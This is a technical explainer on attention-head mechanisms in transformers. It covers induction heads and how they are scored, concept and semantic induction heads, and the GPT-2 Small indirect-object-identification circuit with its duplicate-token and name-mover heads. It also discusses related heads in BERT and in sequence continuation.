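An induction head continues a sequence that has begun to repeat. On text of the form [A][B] … [A], it attends from the second [A] to [B] and raises the logit of [B], so the model predicts [B] again. The head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, as in the "cat dog cat" example.

### One repeat, position by position

Take the text "Mr and Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs", and suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". The previous-token head marks each position with the preceding token, and the induction head compares the current token with these marks. With invented scores, the second "Mrs" gives:

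| Position | Token | Mark (preceding token) | Score with the query "Mrs" | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | none | 0 | 0.006 |
| 2 | and | Mr | 0 | 0.006 |
| 3 | Mrs | and | 0 | 0.006 |
| 4 | D | Mrs | 5 | 0.949 |
| 5 | urs | D | 0 | 0.006 |
| 6 | ley | urs | 0 | 0.006 |
| 7 | smiled | ley | 0 | 0.006 |
| 8 | . | smiled | 0 | 0.006 |
| 9 | Mrs | . | 0 | 0.006 |

Only position 4 has the mark "Mrs", so it gets nearly all the attention, and the OV circuit raises the logit of "D". Once "D" is added to the text, it becomes the next query and matches the mark at position 5, so the head copies "urs". It copies "ley" in the next step.

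The induction head gives no extra attention to the earlier "Mrs" at position 3, whereas heads 0.1 and 0.5 of GPT-2 Small would attend to that copy. The identity of the attended token hardly affects an induction head's attention and matters only to the OV circuit. This is also why an ordinary one-layer model has no induction heads. A first-layer head computes its score from the tokens at two positions, and "D" by itself contains no information about "Mrs".

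*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second route in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its position, 3. The induction head's query shifts this by one and matches position 4. This route works only in models that add position vectors to the residual stream. Both routes produce the same attention pattern in the induction head, so the pattern cannot be used to distinguish them, but removing the previous-token head would break only the first route.

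### Prefix-matching and copying scores

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on random tokens, where a model cannot rely on which words usually go together. To compute the prefix-matching score, they repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and average the share of attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies.

The copying score tests the OV circuit. It converts what the head writes into a contribution $\ell_t$ to the logit of each token $t$ in the sample, keeps only the contributions above the average $\bar\ell$, and takes the attended token's share:

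$$\frac{r_{\text{attended}}}{\sum_t r_t}, \qquad r_t = \max(0,\ \ell_t - \bar\ell)$$

The researchers then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1.

A head can score high on prefix matching but low on copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, a head that copies text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying, while a head that helps with translation scored 0.85 and 0.20. Models with more than 16 layers also had a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads have QK circuits that match like those of an induction head, but their OV circuits do not favour the matched token. In GPT-2 Small, later heads use some induction heads as a signal that a name has occurred before.

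*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the prefix-matching score alone identifies induction heads more cleanly. It cites a 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads in order of copying score, starting with the lowest. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the start, which suggests that nearly all heads copy a little. The prefix-matching score is also more relevant to a study of matching, but it counts only matches between identical tokens.

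### Evidence from small models

Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. When they gave the model a random sequence repeated three times, the heads attended to the tokens that the theory predicts. For each head, they also checked the eigenvalues of the OV circuit and of the QK circuit as it acts on the previous-token head's output. In the induction heads, both sets were overwhelmingly positive, as expected if the OV circuit copies tokens and the QK circuit matches them. The researchers had selected these heads for reading strongly from the previous-token head, which does not require positive eigenvalues, so the check was not circular.

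To study how much induction heads contribute to a model's predictions, Olsson's group measured in-context learning in 34 models. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to work with. The group measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, in units called nats.

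Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in models with at least two layers. Induction heads formed during the same period. Neither change happened in the one-layer models.

The models' errors also changed as expected from this mechanism. On the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, the models got better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

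To go beyond coincidence in time, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. This gives a single layer what an induction head needs. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier. But the change makes the preceding token available to every head for any purpose, so it does not completely isolate induction.

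The strongest evidence comes from ablation, in which the researchers set one head's output to zero at a time while keeping all attention patterns as they were in the intact model. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They considered the same result only suggestive for small models with MLPs, since an MLP can combine the outputs of several heads. Removing any one of most other heads increased in-context learning, probably because the damaged model had lost other ways of predicting some tokens, so copying contributed more. A higher in-context learning score therefore doesn't always mean a better model.

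Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and had only about 15 snapshots from training. The evidence for these models was mostly correlational, and they acknowledged that other combinations of heads might form during the same period of training and matter more. Later papers sometimes omit that the ablations covered only smaller models. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, for example, summarises the result as showing that ablating induction heads removes most in-context learning, without mentioning model size.

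### How much the two-head account explains

The account with one previous-token head and one induction head is incomplete even in small models. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test on two-layer models. His team replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row, as in [A][B][C] … [A][B], recovered another 10%.

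Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, used path patching and got much lower scores, with 28.2% for the simplest account. Letting the query and the key draw on the last three tokens raised their refined account's score from 48.6% to 55.2%. So in this model, the match covers a short phrase as well as a single token.

To find what was still missing, the researchers examined individual tokens in a news article about the musician Jon Batiste. The reduced model did worse on tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport" that had appeared earlier, even when the words before them were different. The researchers proposed that one of the two induction heads, 1.5, also does what they call parroting, in which it attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur, regardless of the current token, and copies them. Allowing for this brought the score to 73.5%. Parroting involves no matching, so a head can have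 a high prefix-matching score and still do part of its copying for another reason.

The gap between 65% and 28.2% is partly due to differences between the tests. Scherlis replaced only the attention scores, while path patching also replaced much of what entered the values. The path-patching test also counted every deviation in loss on every token, whether the reduced model did better or worse. In the same article, "Newport Folk" comes before "Newport Jazz". The full model wrongly expected "Folk" the second time, and a reduced model with weaker induction did better on "Jazz". The test counted this improvement against the account as much as it would have counted an error.

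### Looser matches

Tests on random tokens show whether a head can match exact copies, but the same head may match other things in ordinary text. Olsson's group tested one of their induction heads on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions in earlier lines of the same type. It often skipped lines of another type, even when they shared a word with the current line.

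The researchers suggested that the head might follow a general rule for similar items, with exact copies as a special case, or that it might compare whatever earlier layers provide, which on random text is little more than the tokens themselves. They could not tell which explanation was right because they had no way to break down a large model's attention scores.

Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution, which traces attention scores to features in the query and key, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Like previous-token heads, several heads first move information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature for "the last token was 'Aunt'" becomes active. But their attention scores come mostly from a feature for first names in the query and a feature for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or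 "Mr", in the key. These heads seem to attend to the preceding token at least partly because it is a title and the current token is a name. The analysis left out position, which may also contribute.

In the second step, other heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". Their scores are higher because "Sally" is a name, and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the key-side features for the second property, the model stopped repeating "Sally". They left the values unchanged, so "Sally" could still be copied, and the failure must have come from where the heads attended. The model also still predicted that an aunt's name should follow. This is good evidence that the match depends on a category. However, the prompt mentions only one relative, so the category alone is enough to find the right name. A text with both an Aunt Sally and an Uncle Bob would be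 a harder test.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining what a head does across a broad sample of text. They found induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and the first items of two lists. Another head matches rhymes. In a poem with one line ending in "dream" and a later one ending in "gleam", it attends from the last token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream".

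This is the [A][B] … [A] pattern with a sound in place of [A] and a line break in place of [B]. QK attribution for this example pairs a feature for the sound at the end of the current line with a feature for "newline after an 'ee' sound". The OV circuit turns "this token is a line break" into a prediction of a line break. Luger and colleagues conclude that the loose matching happens entirely in the QK circuit and that the head then copies like any other induction head. They support this with attributions, not with an intervention on the rhyme features.

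They also computed a version of the prefix-matching score on ordinary text and found that it doesn't track these looser matches, because it counts only identical tokens. In Haiku, early induction heads often copy literally, and those in the middle layers match more loosely. This order may not hold in other models. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Olsson and colleagues examined, the translation head was in layer 7 of 40 and the literal copying head was in layer 21.

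### Copying a word's meaning

Literal copying works for a line break because the token is the same in both places, but it usually fails in translation. A head that attends to "child" in an English sentence and copies it literally would put an English word into the French translation.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy the meaning of a whole word instead of its next token. They call these concept induction heads and the ordinary kind token induction heads. To find them in four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, they used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The clean prompt contains random tokens followed by the word, then the same random tokens again. In the corrupted prompt, the first half consists of other tokens. The researchers copied each head's output at the last repeated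 random token from the clean run into the corrupted one. They then measured how much this raised the probability of the word's second token, $c_2$, averaged over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of 1,024 names and terms:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big[P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\big]$$

A head that copies only the next token would supply "w". If a head raises the probability of "ax", the token after "w", it probably carries information about the whole word. The test for token induction heads replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one.

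Few heads were both token induction heads and concept induction heads. Just before a repeated "windowpane", token induction heads attended to "window", the next token, while concept induction heads attended to "ane", the end of the word, where models tend to store its meaning. The text before the word was always an exact repeat of random tokens, so the scores measure what a head copies but don't test how loosely it can match earlier text.

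Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages. In Llama-2-7b, removing token induction heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation intact. Removing concept induction heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not literal copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words when either type was removed, because it can copy them using the other type. With 32 token induction heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The two types of head were less clearly separated for single-token words, and removing token induction heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b.

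In another experiment, they ran a prompt that translates the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and patched the outputs of its top 80 concept induction heads into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". These heads therefore supply the word's meaning, while something else determines the language. This may also explain why the translation head described earlier had a low copying score, since Olsson's group suspected that later layers had to process its output further.

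A "semantic induction head" is different again. It attends to one word and raises the logit of a related word from the same text. For example, it might attend to "pen" and raise "writing", because a pen is used for writing. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for such heads among the 384 in InternLM2-1.8B. They considered only cases where the first word got more than 2.2 times as much attention as any other position, and calculated the related word's share of the total logit increase among the tokens in the text so far. For the links between verbs and their subjects or objects, this share reached almost 0.3 in some heads. It stayed below 0.1 in a control that used the tenth token of the text in place of the related word.

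Here the relation lies in what the head writes. The test doesn't depend on why the head attends to "pen", so a semantic induction head in this sense doesn't have to match anything.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning can also refer more narrowly to few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues chose to measure the broader kind. Ren and colleagues found that the two develop at different times. In a 20-layer model they trained, later tokens became easier to predict from the start of training. The model began to answer in the format of the examples after about 1.6 billion training tokens, but began to give the right answers only after about 4 billion. Around that time, the scores of some semantic induction heads rose and the copying scores of some other heads fell. A falling copying score makes sense if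 literal copying often gives the wrong label, but the only evidence linking these changes to few-shot learning is their timing.

Interventions also point to function vector heads, which carry information about the task. Their outputs from a few examples of antonyms can make a model produce antonyms in a new context. Feucht and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who argue that few-shot learning depends mainly on these heads rather than on token induction heads. They also cite a study that calls function vector heads "symbolic induction heads" and attributes to them a form of induction over abstract variables.

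Their own experiments suggest that concept induction heads and function vector heads do different things. When they patched function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model kept the word's meaning but gave it in English. Removing function vector heads also significantly damaged the tasks that require more than literal copying. But the two groups overlap. In both Llama models, the same head had the highest concept induction score and the highest function vector score.

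## Heads that detect a repeated name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Induction alone does not give this answer, because "the" followed the earlier "to". The model has to work out which name the second clause has already used. Researchers call this task indirect object identification.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small identifies the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates, in both name orders, using 100 single-token English first names. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A follow-up, *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, tested all of the roughly 9 million sentences in which the repeated name comes first. The model preferred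 the wrong name in 1.3% of them, or about 125,000.

### The circuit

Wang's group found a circuit of 26 heads. The table shows what each class does in the example sentence.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, and more weakly 0.10 | Second "John" | First "John" | Marks the repeat |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Prepares the match for the induction heads |
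| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, and more weakly 5.8, 5.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Marks the repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Final "to" | Varies | Mostly replaces missing name movers |

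The "S" in S-inhibition stands for "subject", the repeated name. The induction heads have an unusual role here, supplying a signal that "John" has occurred before instead of predicting "went" again.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Maria gave a drink to". They first patched the paths that lead directly to the logits, which revealed the name movers. These heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

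The four S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. Patching the paths from these heads to the queries made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention on the second "John", so the information they pass on must already be at that position.

### Evidence for the duplicate token heads

The last step was to patch paths from earlier heads into the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John". Patching the paths from four heads significantly reduced the logit difference. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. The other two, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John" itself, and Wang and colleagues named them duplicate token heads.

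Path patching shows that the model uses the output of these heads, but a head could have this effect by relaying a match that an earlier head made. Head 0.1 cannot be doing this, because it is in the first layer and reads only the embeddings. Head 3.0 comes after three layers that could have done part of the matching.

To test the heads outside the task, the researchers gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, and measured the average attention from each repeated token to its earlier copy. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 ranked among the top three of the model's 144 heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) computes head scores the same way and lists head 0.5 as a third duplicate token head, although head 0.5 is not in the circuit. A head can therefore match repeated tokens very well without contributing noticeably to this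 task.

Head 0.10 did not stand out on random tokens, but in ordinary text it attends from a repeated name to the earlier copy, and in this task it affects the S-inhibition heads' keys. According to *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, only about a quarter of its attention goes to repeats, and this share falls exponentially with the distance between the copies. The random-token test puts the copies 100 tokens apart, so it may miss a head that detects nearby repeats.

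Removing heads from the isolated circuit gives a rough idea of their importance. Without heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0, the circuit's logit difference was only 0.60. Restoring only 0.1 raised it to 1.90, only 0.10 to 1.66, and only 3.0 to 1.05. Without the four induction heads, it was 0.97. So neither group can fully replace the other, at least when the model's heads outside the circuit are also removed.

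The circuit may include induction head 5.5 but not its neighbour 5.1 because usually only the name itself repeats in the name task. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 5.1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row repeat, while 5.5 needs only one repeated token. When they shortened longer repeats in real text to a single token, the average attention of 5.1 to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of 5.5 stayed at 0.43.

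### Where the name stood, or which name it was

The S-inhibition heads could reduce the name movers' attention to "John" through a token signal or a position signal. A token signal would reduce attention to the name "John" wherever it occurs, while a position signal would reduce attention to the place where the repeated name first appeared, whatever name is there.

In the original sentence the two signals agree. Wang's group separated them by taking the S-inhibition heads' output from other sentences and patching it into the original:

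- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the same repeated name, but its first occurrence is in the other place. This inverts the position signal only.
- "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Peter gave a drink to" keeps the place but has an unrelated name, which makes the token signal useless.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" keeps the place, but now "Mary" repeats. This inverts the token signal only.

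The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" then depended on both signals:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers with an average error of 7% of the original difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $T$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the inverted one. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. Inverting the position signal alone is enough to make the model give "John" the higher score.

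The researchers then patched the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads in the same way. Altering the position signal caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads, while altering the name but keeping its place caused less than 8% of that drop. These heads compare tokens, but the rest of the circuit uses their output almost entirely for location information. The token signal probably comes directly from the second "John", since the S-inhibition heads attend to it and its position already contains the name.

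Wang and colleagues did not know what form the position signal takes. Adding text at the start of the sentence changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57, which ruled out absolute position. They expected the signal to depend mainly on the distance between the two occurrences of the name.

Kissane and colleagues instead found three sparse autoencoder features in the output of layer 5 that affect the task. All three respond to repeated tokens that previously appeared just before or after "and". They tested this by patching the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". First they used sentences with different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, where 0% is the result of zeroing these outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.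 The signal must therefore depend heavily on the word "and", though the remaining 43% suggests that other cues contribute. The experiment covers the layers with the induction heads, so it does not show what heads 0.1 and 3.0 write.

Two studies of later heads fit this account. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) split the weight matrices of S-inhibition heads into components that each write along a single direction. They then replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of one such direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether name mover head 9.9 attended less to the first or the second name in the sentence, regardless of which name was repeated.

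Franco and colleagues found that the signals determining where head 9.9 attends also point in roughly opposite directions for the two name orders. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at the final "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. So 9.9, the name mover, is also a matching head here, and it matches a role in the sentence instead of a name. When the correct name comes first, the circuit relies on vaguer signals about parallel structure.

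### The checks that the original study omitted

Wang's group listed several checks they had skipped for lack of time. For the duplicate token heads, they had not tested whether the QK matrix acts as a collision detector, giving a high score when the same token is at both positions, or whether the OV matrix copies position information. For the induction heads, they had not analysed the weights to confirm copying and composition, or worked out how the heads' output becomes a position signal.

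A direct collision test would score every token in the vocabulary as a query against every token as a key. If the head is a collision detector, the highest score in each row should be on the diagonal, where the query and key are the same token. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a test of this kind on negative name mover 10.7. When the query was a token's output vector and the key was the first MLP's output for a token, the diagonal score was the highest in 95.72% of rows. When the same kind of vector was used for both query and key, the diagonal stood out much less. Head 10.7 therefore seems to match a token that the model is about to predict with an earlier occurrence of that token, rather than detect equal vectors in general.

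Researchers do not seem to have published a comparable test for heads 0.1 and 3.0. For 0.1, the best substitute is Balogh's comparison of exact repeats with synonyms, which is good evidence that the head matches tokens but covers only the words Balogh chose. Testing 3.0 from its weights is harder because its queries and keys also depend on the output of the first three layers.

Later work has looked more closely at what these heads write. The weight analysis in *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* indicates that head 0.1, like 0.5, writes an average of the positions of a token's copies. Head 0.1's attention falls exponentially with distance, so nearby copies dominate its average. These findings support the idea that 0.1 passes on a location, but the analysis mostly concerns 0.5 and did not test whether the S-inhibition heads use what 0.1 writes.

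Merullo and colleagues split head 3.0's OV matrix into 64 components and measured how strongly each one connects to the S-inhibition heads. Two components connected far more strongly than any other, whereas comparing whole matrices gave mostly noise. Adding or subtracting the output of these two components at one of the first two names, just before the S-inhibition heads, changed which name the name mover avoided. Random heads and other components had no such effect.

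*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) reached a similar result by splitting weight matrices into parts that each read or write an interpretable feature. Without any information about the circuit, the method found a "duplicate name" component in the output matrix of head 3.0, which feeds into S-inhibition head 8.6. The study explains what head 3.0 sends to later heads, but the label "duplicate name" does not show how the head finds the duplicate.

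### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness is 87%. They computed the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats.

A circuit can have high faithfulness and still be missing relevant parts. If two components of a model do the same job, a circuit with only one of them performs just as well. The researchers therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the results. If the circuit includes everything relevant, both should get worse by about the same amount. They roughly did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, the gap between the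 circuit and the model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing.

The name movers show how such gaps arise. When Wang's group removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The group selected the eight with the largest effects as backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, one favours the first "John" and one favours the second. The negative name movers also suppressed "Mary" less after the removal, and head 10.7 began to promote it. The group suggested that the model learned this redundancy from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but did not test the idea.

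Variengien, who co-wrote the paper, later applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It replaces each activation with one from another sentence that the explanation treats as equivalent. In a version that kept only the direct connections between heads in the circuit, 22% of the logit difference remained, with a spread of ±64 percentage points. Variengien interpreted this to mean that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths without a short description also matter.

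### When both names repeat

If the model relies on detecting repeated names, it should make more mistakes when the correct name is repeated too. Wang and colleagues tested this with passages in which John and Mary go somewhere together, a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" follows, and then John gives something away. As a control, they used the same passages with "John" in the middle sentence.

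| Passage | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra "John" | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra "Mary" | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence does not cause the errors by itself, so the second "Mary" must cause them. This fits the circuit, and the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John".

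The result is also a problem for the simplest description of the circuit, in which the model finds all the names, discards those that repeat and outputs the one that is left. Both names repeat in these passages, so none is left, yet the model still preferred the right one in about 77% of cases. It must use other information to choose between them. The researchers did not investigate what that information is, and they acknowledged that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

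### Solving the task without a duplicate detector

GPT-2 Small learned the task as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* reports on tiny models trained only on this task. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and an end marker, and the model must give the name that was not repeated. With six names, there are 60 possible inputs. A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5, while a model with two heads in the same layer was always right.

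This model has no separate duplicate detector, and its architecture doesn't allow one. The end marker is always the same token at the same position, so its query never changes. The score it gives a name depends only on that name and its position, not on the other names. At the third position, a head could compare the third name with the first two, but the model has no later layer to use the result.

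Instead, the model adds and subtracts. One head attends to the first two names and writes roughly their sum. The other writes roughly the right name minus the wrong one:

$$(\text{Mary} + \text{John}) + (\text{Mary} - \text{John}) = 2\,\text{Mary}$$

The wrong name is always in the third position, so the model can subtract the name there without checking for a match. Consistent with this, the second head attended mainly to the third position when the study gave all names the same embedding.

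The paper also reports that the second head, like the third, attends to the unrepeated name, but the softmax can produce this pattern without any comparison between names. Suppose the head always gives "Ann" a score of 2 and "Bob" a score of 0. Ignoring the markers, the weights for "Ann Bob Bob" are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and those for "Bob Ann Ann" are 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. On average, the unrepeated name in first place gets 0.43 and the first copy of the repeated name gets 0.29. The unrepeated name gets more only because, when "Ann" is repeated, its second copy takes attention away from the first.

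A model can therefore do this version of the task without a duplicate detector, but this version is unusually easy. The repeated name has no fixed position in natural sentences, and the study did not test longer or more varied inputs. Without position information, the two-head model was right only about 70% of the time.

A second model in the study, with two layers of one head each, learned a solution closer to GPT-2's, in which one head compares names and another depends on its output. In the first layer, attention from the third name depended on which earlier name it repeated. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's values lowered accuracy by 93%, and removing it from the queries lowered accuracy by almost 100%.

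### Inferring repeat detection from similar outputs

Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, looked for repeated-token heads in BERT without changing anything inside the model. For each head, they computed the dot product of every pair of output vectors across the 128 positions of a text, then checked which pairs of tokens had the highest values. In most heads of the last layer, these tokens were usually close together and often in the same sentence. Head 8 instead had high values for identical tokens across the whole text. In a passage about airport policing, for example, its pairs included several occurrences of "airport", but also "airports" with "airport" and "from" with "to".

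Halevi and colleagues describe this as recognising repeated tokens, which goes further than their evidence. The dot product of two outputs measures whether the head writes similar vectors at two positions. Two copies of "airport" can get similar outputs even if neither attends to the other, for instance if each attends mostly to itself. Long vectors can also have a large dot product without being very similar. Wang's group had evidence that heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from one copy to the other and that later heads use the result. A comparable test for head 8 in BERT would replace one "airport" with another word and measure whether the head's output at the other copy changes.

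## Heads that detect members of the same sequence: numerals, number words and months

The duplicate token heads in the name task match a word with an identical one, but to continue "2, 3, 4, 5", a model has to relate different tokens. These tokens share a type (numerals) and follow an order (each is one more than the last). Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) reported in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* that GPT-2 Small has different attention heads for these two relations. Head 1.5 links items of the same type in any order, and head 4.4 links them only when they are in order.

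### Prompts and pruning

Lan and colleagues studied three tasks, one each for Arabic numerals, number words and months. A typical prompt begins "Anne born in 2. Chelsea born in 3.", continues the pattern with 4 and 5, and ends with a fifth name and "born in", so the model should continue with "6". Because of the filler words, the model has to pick out the members of the sequence from other text. The values ran from 1 to 12 so that numbers and months could be compared, and each task had 1,536 prompts built from the same templates. The researchers kept only prompts on which the model gave the right answer at least twice the probability of the wrong one, so their results describe cases that GPT-2 Small handles well.

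The wrong answer was always the last sequence member in the prompt, so the logit difference is the score for "6" minus the score for "5". Performance is the share of the intact model's logit difference that remains after ablation.

In the corrupted prompts, random members of the same type replaced the original ones, and the filler stayed the same. For example, "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4". The last two members were never in order.

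They then looked for the smallest set of components that could still do each task:

1. Start with all 144 heads and 12 MLPs.
2. Take a component from the last layer and replace its output with its average over the corrupted prompts.
3. If performance falls below 80%, put the component back. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Work back to the first layer, then forward to the last, and repeat until a sweep removes nothing.

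Path patching with the same threshold then showed which connections between the remaining components mattered.

This procedure stops just above its threshold, so the three circuits scored 81.0%, 81.1% and 80.3% on their own tasks. The researchers also found several slightly different circuits with similar scores, though the most important heads appeared in most of them. The circuits' scores on each other's tasks varied widely. The number-word circuit scored 87% on numerals, but on number words the numeral circuit scored only 48% and the months circuit 32%. The numeral circuit scored 114% on months. GPT-2 Small's circuit for the name task scored below zero on all three tasks, so the three circuits share more than the heads that every task needs.

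### The proposed circuit

Lan's group proposed the following division of labour, which they presented as a hypothesis.

| Component | Acts at | Attends to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1.5 | Each member | Earlier members of the same type | Detects similar members |
| Head 4.4 | Each member | Earlier members, if they are in order | Detects a sequence |
| Head 7.11 | Final "in" | All members, most strongly the recent ones | Brings the sequence to the last token |
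| Head 9.1 | Final "in" | The last member | Raises the logit of the next member |
| MLP 9 | Final "in" | | Turns the last member into the next one |

Path patching supports connections from heads 1.5 and 4.4 to head 7.11, and from heads 4.4 and 7.11 to head 9.1. The evidence for each head's role comes mostly from its attention patterns.

### Shuffled numerals and ordered months

When every sequence is in order, heads 1.5 and 4.4 have similar attention patterns. To tell them apart, Lan and colleagues used prompts with numerals in random order and months in order. In head 1.5, numerals still attended to numerals and months to months. In head 4.4, months still attended to months, but numerals no longer attended to numerals. Head 4.4 had linked the numerals when both sequences were in order, so shuffling them must have caused the change. Lan and colleagues did not report the reverse test for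 GPT-2 Small, with months shuffled and numerals in order.

A head that attends a fixed distance back could also produce these patterns, because successive members in the prompts are always the same number of tokens apart. But such a head would also link the names, which are just as evenly spaced, and Lan's group observed that names did not attend to names.

Migliarini's work makes it unlikely that head 1.5 is linking words with the same preceding word, although every member follows the word "in". Only the first layer's attention heads could pass information about the preceding word to head 1.5, and replacing their output with its average hardly affected head 1.5.

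It is less clear which types head 1.5 covers. Lan's group described the head as specific to sequence members, such as numbers and months, because first names did not attend to each other. But Migliarini found that "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", which don't belong to any ordered sequence. The head must therefore respond to a wider set of categories, and no one has explained why that set excludes first names.

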